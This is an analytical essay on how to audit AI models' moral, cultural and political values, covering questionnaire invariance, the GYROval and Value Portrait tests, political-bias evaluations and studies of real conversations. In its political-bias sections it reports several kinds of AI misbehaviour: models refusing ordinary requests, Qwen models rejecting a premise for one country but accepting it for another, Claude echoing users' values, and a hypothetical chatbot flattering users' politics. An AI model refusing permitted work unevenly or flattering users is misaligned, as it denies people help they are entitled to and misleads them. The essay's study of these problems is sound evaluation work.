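Most cross-cultural questionnaires are written in one language and translated into others. Researchers then keep the items that work everywhere. In a more inclusive method, people in several cultures write items independently. Researchers then translate all the items into a common language and keep those that translate well and pass testing.

Klaus Boehnke, a professor of social science methodology at Constructor University in Bremen, has long criticised the usual practice. BIGSSS's *A plea to demystify measurement equivalence* (2023) describes an essay in which he calls for more fairness in comparative psychology. In 2026 he went further and proposed doing without translation.

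Researchers in each culture would first agree that a construct, such as purity, can be measured there. Each team would write its own items, collect answers in its own language, and use factor analysis to rank the items by how strongly they load on the main factor. An analyst would then match the items by rank, treating the strongest item in each country as the same variable, and run the usual test for invariance. The matched items need not have the same content. In a hypothetical example, the strongest purity item might be about modest dress in one country and about washing before entering a shrine in another.

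This lets every society define purity by what matters most there. It could also support some comparisons, such as whether regard for purity rises with age equally steeply in both places. Comparing averages is much harder to justify. If one society averages 4.2 on the dress item and the other averages 4.2 on the washing item, they may care equally about purity, or one team may have written a milder item. Equal intercepts mean little when the questions differ, so even passing a test of scalar invariance would not show which explanation is right.

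An auditor could still use the method by having a model answer each country's own items in that country's language, then reporting where it would fall among the people there, for example above 30% of respondents in one country and above 80% in another. The model's own intercept would remain unknown, but no translated item would favour one country over another.

Some questionnaires are made for a single society. In Iran, MFQ-1 was difficult even to translate, and one of the troublesome items was about acts being wrong because they are "unnatural". Researchers there built a model of moral values from what Iranians said. A questionnaire of this kind suits a developer who wants to know how well a chatbot serves Iranians, but it cannot show whether the chatbot's moral values are closer to Iranians' than to Americans'.

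### What a narrow scale can achieve

The Moral Vitalism Scale measures the belief that good and evil are real forces that can influence people and events. The psychologist Brock Bastian and colleagues developed it with American and Australian samples. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* tested it on 3,202 university students, most of them in cultural groups of about 100.

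The scale began with eight items, three of them reverse-keyed, such as one stating that good and evil are human constructions. The eight items did not fit together in many of the groups, so the researchers dropped the three reverse-keyed ones. The remaining five still failed the tests of exact invariance across groups. Forcing the loadings to be equal across groups lowered CFI by .045, more than the usual limit of .01.

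They passed the more lenient test of approximate invariance, but only after the researchers let three of the five intercepts vary more widely. Fit was then .061 on an index that should be above .05 and ideally near .50. The paper's discussion mentions only one freely varying intercept, but its analysis and list of limitations both show that only two of the five were invariant, the minimum for partial invariance.

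Despite this narrow pass, the groups' averages hardly depended on which model was used. Averages from the exact scalar model, which fitted badly, correlated at .99 with those from the final model. Students in Asian countries, the United States and Northern Cyprus believed most in forces of good and evil, and students in Western Europe believed least.

A short scale about a single belief, given to similar people everywhere, can produce averages that are roughly comparable across 28 groups. Leaving out the items that would have revealed a habit of agreeing helped make the averages comparable, but the paper acknowledges that such a habit may affect the scores. That may be tolerable when testing people, but those items are most needed when testing models, whose answers depend far more on response bias.

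The table compares the options on the points that matter for an audit.

| Instrument | Who wrote the items | Where tested | Comparability of averages | Suitability for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ-2 | Psychologists working in the United States | 25 populations, 19 of them for invariance | Approximate for five foundations, doubtful for purity | Many items about feelings; none reverse-keyed |
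| Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire | Researchers in Britain | Britain, then other single countries | Not established | General rules; some reverse-keyed items in the original pool |
| Boehnke's separately written items | Researchers in each society | A proposal | Unlikely | Models can answer each society's items in its language |
| Moral Vitalism Scale | Bastian and colleagues | Students in 28 groups | Partial and approximate | One narrow belief; no reverse-keyed items left |

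### What comparable items leave out

Choosing items that work everywhere does not necessarily remove the moral concerns on which societies differ most, though in principle it could. An item can get very different answers in two countries and still be invariant, as long as the difference matches a difference in the construct it measures. Egyptians may rate chastity far higher than the Irish do, and the item will still pass if Egyptians also value purity more in general.

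The danger arises when societies disagree about what purity includes. Atari and colleagues cite a study in which Brahmins in India considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. None of MFQ-2's items covers food or mourning. If an item covered this rule, nearly everyone in Ireland would probably give it the lowest rating. An item that everyone answers alike cannot correlate with other items, so its loading there would be close to zero. During development, the researchers looked for items whose answers clustered at one end of the scale in any of the cultures, so this one would have been an early candidate for removal.

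An audit based only on shared items can then miss the largest disagreement. Suppose a population averages 4.0 on three purity items that work in every culture and 4.5 on three local ones about food and mourning, while a model averages 4.0 on the shared items and 1.5 on the local ones. The model matches the population on the shared items, but its average across all six is 1.5 points lower.

*The mismeasure of culture* would keep the local items, since it does not require cultural constructs to be invariant. That is sensible for research on Brahmins, but it does not make an Indian average comparable with an Irish one. Auditors can use shared items to compare countries and local items to compare a model with one population, if they keep the two scores separate. MFQ-2's purity scale combines the two aims in a single score. It includes virginity, swearing and natural medicine to cover the concept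 broadly, and this breadth may be one reason why its averages are so hard to compare.

Some moral concerns are left out before any items are selected. The theory's founders list honour as a possible further foundation, citing the research in Iran, but they left it out of MFQ-2 because they had no measure of it that was valid across cultures. A model could therefore give Iranians advice about family honour that most of them would find shameful, and its six MFQ-2 scores would not show this.

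## Audits based on scenarios and real conversations

Some auditors look at what models choose, recommend or write instead of asking them to describe themselves. This avoids questions that make little sense for a model, such as how upset it gets at foul language, and measures something closer to what users receive. However, a model can still favour the second of two options, just as it can favour high numbers on a questionnaire, and auditors still have to decide whose answers to compare with the model's.

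### GYROval: choices between two legitimate options

Didenko and colleagues published GYROval in September 2026. It presents situations in which both courses of action are legitimate, but one reflects sacred or obedient values and the other secular or emancipative ones. Sacred versus secular and obedient versus emancipative are the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Each axis has four facets, such as scepticism on the first and autonomy on the second. GYROval has one situation for each combination of the eight facets, seven themes (arts, education, family, lifestyle, science, wellness and work) and four roles, or 224 in total. Depending on the role, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges what somebody else has done.

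A model's score is the share of its choices that are secular or emancipative, from 0 to 1. Twenty models took the test in English, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Russian models, and eleven of them also took it in Russian. Two of the Russian models gave identical answers throughout, so the sample is effectively nineteen models.

The scores depended heavily on the kind of situation. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging other people's behaviour, but 57% when acting as agents. Themes mattered almost as much, with averages ranging from 76% for family to 55% for science. Each role has its own 56 situations, so some of the gap between roles may come from the particular situations. Still, two auditors who tested the same models with different mixes of roles and themes could publish very different scores.

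Language made much less difference. Switching to Russian moved a model's score by about 0.03 on average. In an earlier study by the same team, which used short questions and a different theory of culture, answers often varied more between languages than between models. Didenko and colleagues think the more detailed situations made the answers steadier.

The models' rankings were more stable across roles than their scores. The rankings in any two roles correlated at .65 on average on the emancipative axis and .35 on the secular axis. Because each role has different situations, even perfectly stable models would have reached only about .80 and .56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but some other models' ranks changed a lot. T-Lite, a Russian model, was 19th on the emancipative axis in one role and 4th in another. Role also affected some models' scores more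 than others. DeepSeek v3.2's emancipative score varied by 0.07 across the four roles, while GigaChat 2 Max's varied by 0.46, so a developer who plans to use a model as an agent should test it in that role.

GYROval's most serious weakness is the order of its answer options, which was the same for every model. The researchers could identify the position of the secular or emancipative option in 141 items, and it came second in 129 of them. On these 141 items, a model would score 91% by always picking the second option and 9% by always picking the first. The tested models' overall scores ranged only from 55% to 84%, so differences in position preference could account for much of the spread. They could also account for the stable rankings, since a habit of picking the second option would carry over across roles and languages. Didenko and colleagues tried both orders in a pilot and found no substantial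 effect, but they have no record of how many models or items it included. They plan to rerun part of the test with both orders.

Another weakness is that one of the tested models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, drafted the items. Three experts approved 91, which then served as examples for generating the rest, but the published materials do not give the experts' criteria or how often they agreed. Nobody has tested the items on people, so there is no evidence that people with secular values would choose the options that count as secular. The axes come from a survey whose comparability across countries is disputed. Didenko and colleagues do not place models on the map of countries because the units differ. A model's score is a share of its choices, while a country's position is calculated from survey answers. Their results can suggest that one model is more secular than another in these situations,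 but not that it is closer to Swedes than to Egyptians.

### Value Portrait: replies rated by people

Human ratings can show whether an item measures the value on its label. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) checked two existing collections of texts whose labels came from annotators or AI models. They had people rate how similar sample texts were to their own thoughts, and compared the ratings with those people's values. Only 5% of the items in one collection and 10% in the other matched their labels.

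For their own test, the researchers took 104 requests from chatbot conversations, Reddit posts and letters to the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each. Then 681 people, about 46 for each reply, rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and completed the 21-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire. A reply counts as a measure of tradition, regardless of its apparent subject, if people who value tradition more also tend to rate it as closer to their own thinking, with a correlation of at least .3.

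This is a better basis for labels than an annotator's impression, but 46 raters is a small sample. With so few, a correlation passes the threshold by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers checked 520 replies against ten values, or 5,200 combinations, so about 220 would pass even if no reply were related to any value. They found 549 that passed. Many of the test's items may therefore measure nothing, and an auditor should check them with new raters before relying on them.

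Han and colleagues had 44 models rate the replies in the same way. They used three prompts, each with the answer options in both orders, and centred the scores. Most models put benevolence, security and self-direction first, and tradition, power and achievement last.

They also compared GPT-4o's answers in different roles with survey data from 37,498 Europeans. GPT-4o scored 0.58 points higher on tradition when told it was a man than when told it was a woman, but in the survey, women scored 0.11 points higher than men. GPT-4o also exaggerated the difference between left and right on hedonism, which was 0.74 points in its answers and 0.03 in the survey. The result for men and women is firmer, because the survey used questionnaire items rather than replies like GPT-4o's, and that could change the size of a difference but is less likely to reverse its direction.

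The raters all answered in English, and the comparison data are European, so the test cannot yet support claims about how close a model is to people in Indonesia or Nigeria. The requests are realistic, but the test does not directly observe how the model behaves, because the model rates how well a reply matches "its own thoughts" instead of writing one.

### Tests of political even-handedness

Political audits can compare a model's replies to matched requests from opposing sides, without labelling the model's values. If a model writes three careful paragraphs in favour of one party's health policy and a few bullet points in favour of the other's, it is treating them unequally, whatever its moral foundations are. Auditors don't need a human average as a baseline, because they compare the replies with each other.

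Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Some ask for a persuasive essay, others for a story, a joke or an assessment of the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures:

- Even-handedness is whether both replies are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives is whether a reply acknowledges counterarguments.
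- Refusals are replies in which the model declines to help.

Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of replies. Llama 4 refused most often, in 9%.

The ranking partly reflects how Anthropic set up the models. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. The even-handedness score also doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that scores 89% might favour the left in all of its uneven pairs, the right in all of them, or each side equally often, so the score alone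 cannot support a claim of liberal bias.

As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so their agreement is evidence of consistency more than of accuracy. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

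OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. Its test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, and each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 grades every reply separately, from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
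- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models showed more bias on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

The two methods can miss different things. A chatbot that flatters everyone's politics could do well on paired comparisons because it helps both sides equally, but OpenAI's grader would lower its score for amplifying users' views. Grading replies one at a time, however, requires a standard of objectivity, and OpenAI wrote that standard, built the model under test and supplied the grader.

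OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in the ones that do. If one reply in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 10% of the political ones.

Both companies have an interest in looking neutral. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic promoted its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against "woke AI". Users may also judge replies differently from an AI grader. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors had users judge the replies. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, but they saw many models as more neutral after a small change to the prompt.

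#### Choosing the issues and the sides

These tests don't need a theory of moral foundations, but someone has to decide which issues matter and what counts as the opposing view. *Measuring political bias in Claude* deals mainly with current American politics, and OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of the main American parties. OpenAI says early results suggest the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. Even if they do, a model that is fair on gun control could still be unfair on Taiwan's relations with China.

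Matching the sides also takes judgment. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs socialism with capitalism and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, and has models argue for and against each. A critic could object that Obama's natural counterpart is George W. Bush, or that the evidence on some issue favours one side. If the evidence does favour one side, an accurate model should treat the two requests differently, and the test would penalise it for doing so.

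*Polistemics* (2026) tests models as sources of political information in Germany and the Netherlands. Because these countries have several large parties rather than two obvious sides, it measures the gap between the parties with the best and worst scores. Under normal conditions, the scores for German parties were all between 94% and 99%. The gaps grew when the models had imperfect information. In one such condition, the Chinese model Qwen scored 28 percentage points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others, a gap that an audit using only well-documented questions would have missed.

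*Poli-Bias* (2026) applies the idea to international conflicts by giving models legally equivalent scenarios that involve different countries. Control pairs help to separate the effect of the countries from ordinary variation between replies. The effect was largest in two Qwen3.5 models, much of it because they rejected a scenario's premise for one country and accepted it for the other. This happened in 22.3% of one model's pairs and 14.2% of the other's, compared with at most 2.8% for each of the remaining models. Auditors should report refusals separately from the quality of the replies, because a single score doesn't show which of the two differs between countries.

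### Values in real conversations

Companies can also study what their models write to actual users. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. An AI model removed those that were mainly about facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values expressed in Claude's replies and any that users had stated. For instance, if a user complained about a badly matched job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

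This produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These are qualities of a good assistant more than parts of a moral outlook, and few of them appear in human values questionnaires. Values that would matter in a cultural audit, such as filial piety, were much rarer. Three quarters of the values each made up less than 0.04% of the total.

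Users shape these results by choosing the topics, so filial piety may be rare because few people asked Claude about their parents. Claude also repeats users' values, so a count of the values it expresses partly reflects theirs. When it supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same one 20.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted. Strong resistance may be better evidence of Claude's own values, but it occurred in only 3% of conversations, mostly when people wanted harmful or unethical content.

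Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the conversations and took part in 91% of them, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time, but this kind of check catches wrong labels more easily than missing ones. The labels are short English phrases, even for conversations in other languages. Outside auditors cannot repeat the study because only Anthropic has the conversations.

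In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* extended the method to 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three newer models and 20 languages. It condensed the values into four axes, such as warmth versus rigour, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that if a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each asked Claude to assess the same business plan, one might end up thinking better of it than the other.

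The four axes account for only 15% of the variation between conversations. The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, assigned the labels, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out language bias in them. Hindi and Russian speakers may also differ in ways the adjustments missed. Auditors could address both problems by translating the same requests into Hindi and Russian and having native speakers judge the replies.

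### A protocol for a fairer audit

An auditor might suspect that a chatbot gives Norwegians less traditional advice than they want. The steps below would avoid the main failures of earlier audits.

1. State a claim that the results could contradict. Münker concluded that models lean left from how well they imitated each side, which is a different matter. The auditor here might claim that, when adults in Norway ask about family life, the chatbot recommends the traditional option at least 10 percentage points less often than Norwegian adults would. The auditor should set the 10 points before seeing any answers.

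2. Choose a reference population and justify it. PaLM looked conservative beside South Korean students and moderate beside American ones. Norwegian adults are a sensible choice here because they are the chatbot's users, and the sample should match the country in age, sex, region and education. The auditor should report how much Norwegians differ from one another as well as their average. If the audit is to call a gap a fault, it also has to explain why the chatbot ought to match Norwegian opinion.

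3. Test comparability. The people and the chatbot should see the same Norwegian wording. If the audit also compares Norwegians with Egyptians, the questions must pass a test of invariance between the two countries, or the auditor must drop the claim about averages. For the chatbot, the auditor should see whether differently worded questions about tradition give similar results. The auditor should also include attention checks, which can expose models that score close to Norwegians without responding to the questions, as in Andersen and Dichas's audit.

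4. Balance the keying and the order of the options. Half of the statements should be reverse-keyed, and every pair of options should appear in both orders, which GYROval's main test did not do. More situations are worth more than more repetitions. GYROval's models gave nearly the same answer each time, so 30 repetitions of 225 items amounted to about 225 independent observations, not 6,750. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 1,000 items. By the same reasoning, a difference of 10 points takes about 90.

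5. Use two instruments based on different theories. The auditor could combine the tradition items from Schwartz's questionnaire with the family and deference items from the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, adding reverse-keyed versions and collecting Norwegians' answers to them. If the two disagree, the auditor should report both results and make no general claim about tradition. An audit with only one instrument would hide such a conflict, as could easily happen with MFQ-1 and the vignettes about wrongdoing.

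6. Check behaviour. Questionnaire scores have been poor predictors of the advice that models give, so the auditor should also send the chatbot realistic requests, in the role it will have in use, and let it answer freely. One might come from a woman deciding whether to have her child baptised to please her parents. Each request needs a version in which the user leans towards tradition and one in which she leans away from it, to separate the chatbot's own tendency from its habit of repeating users' values. Norwegians with different views should judge which option each reply favours, and others should say what they would advise. If the chatbot's advice turns out to be as traditional as theirs, the original claim is wrong, even if its questionnaire scores are low.
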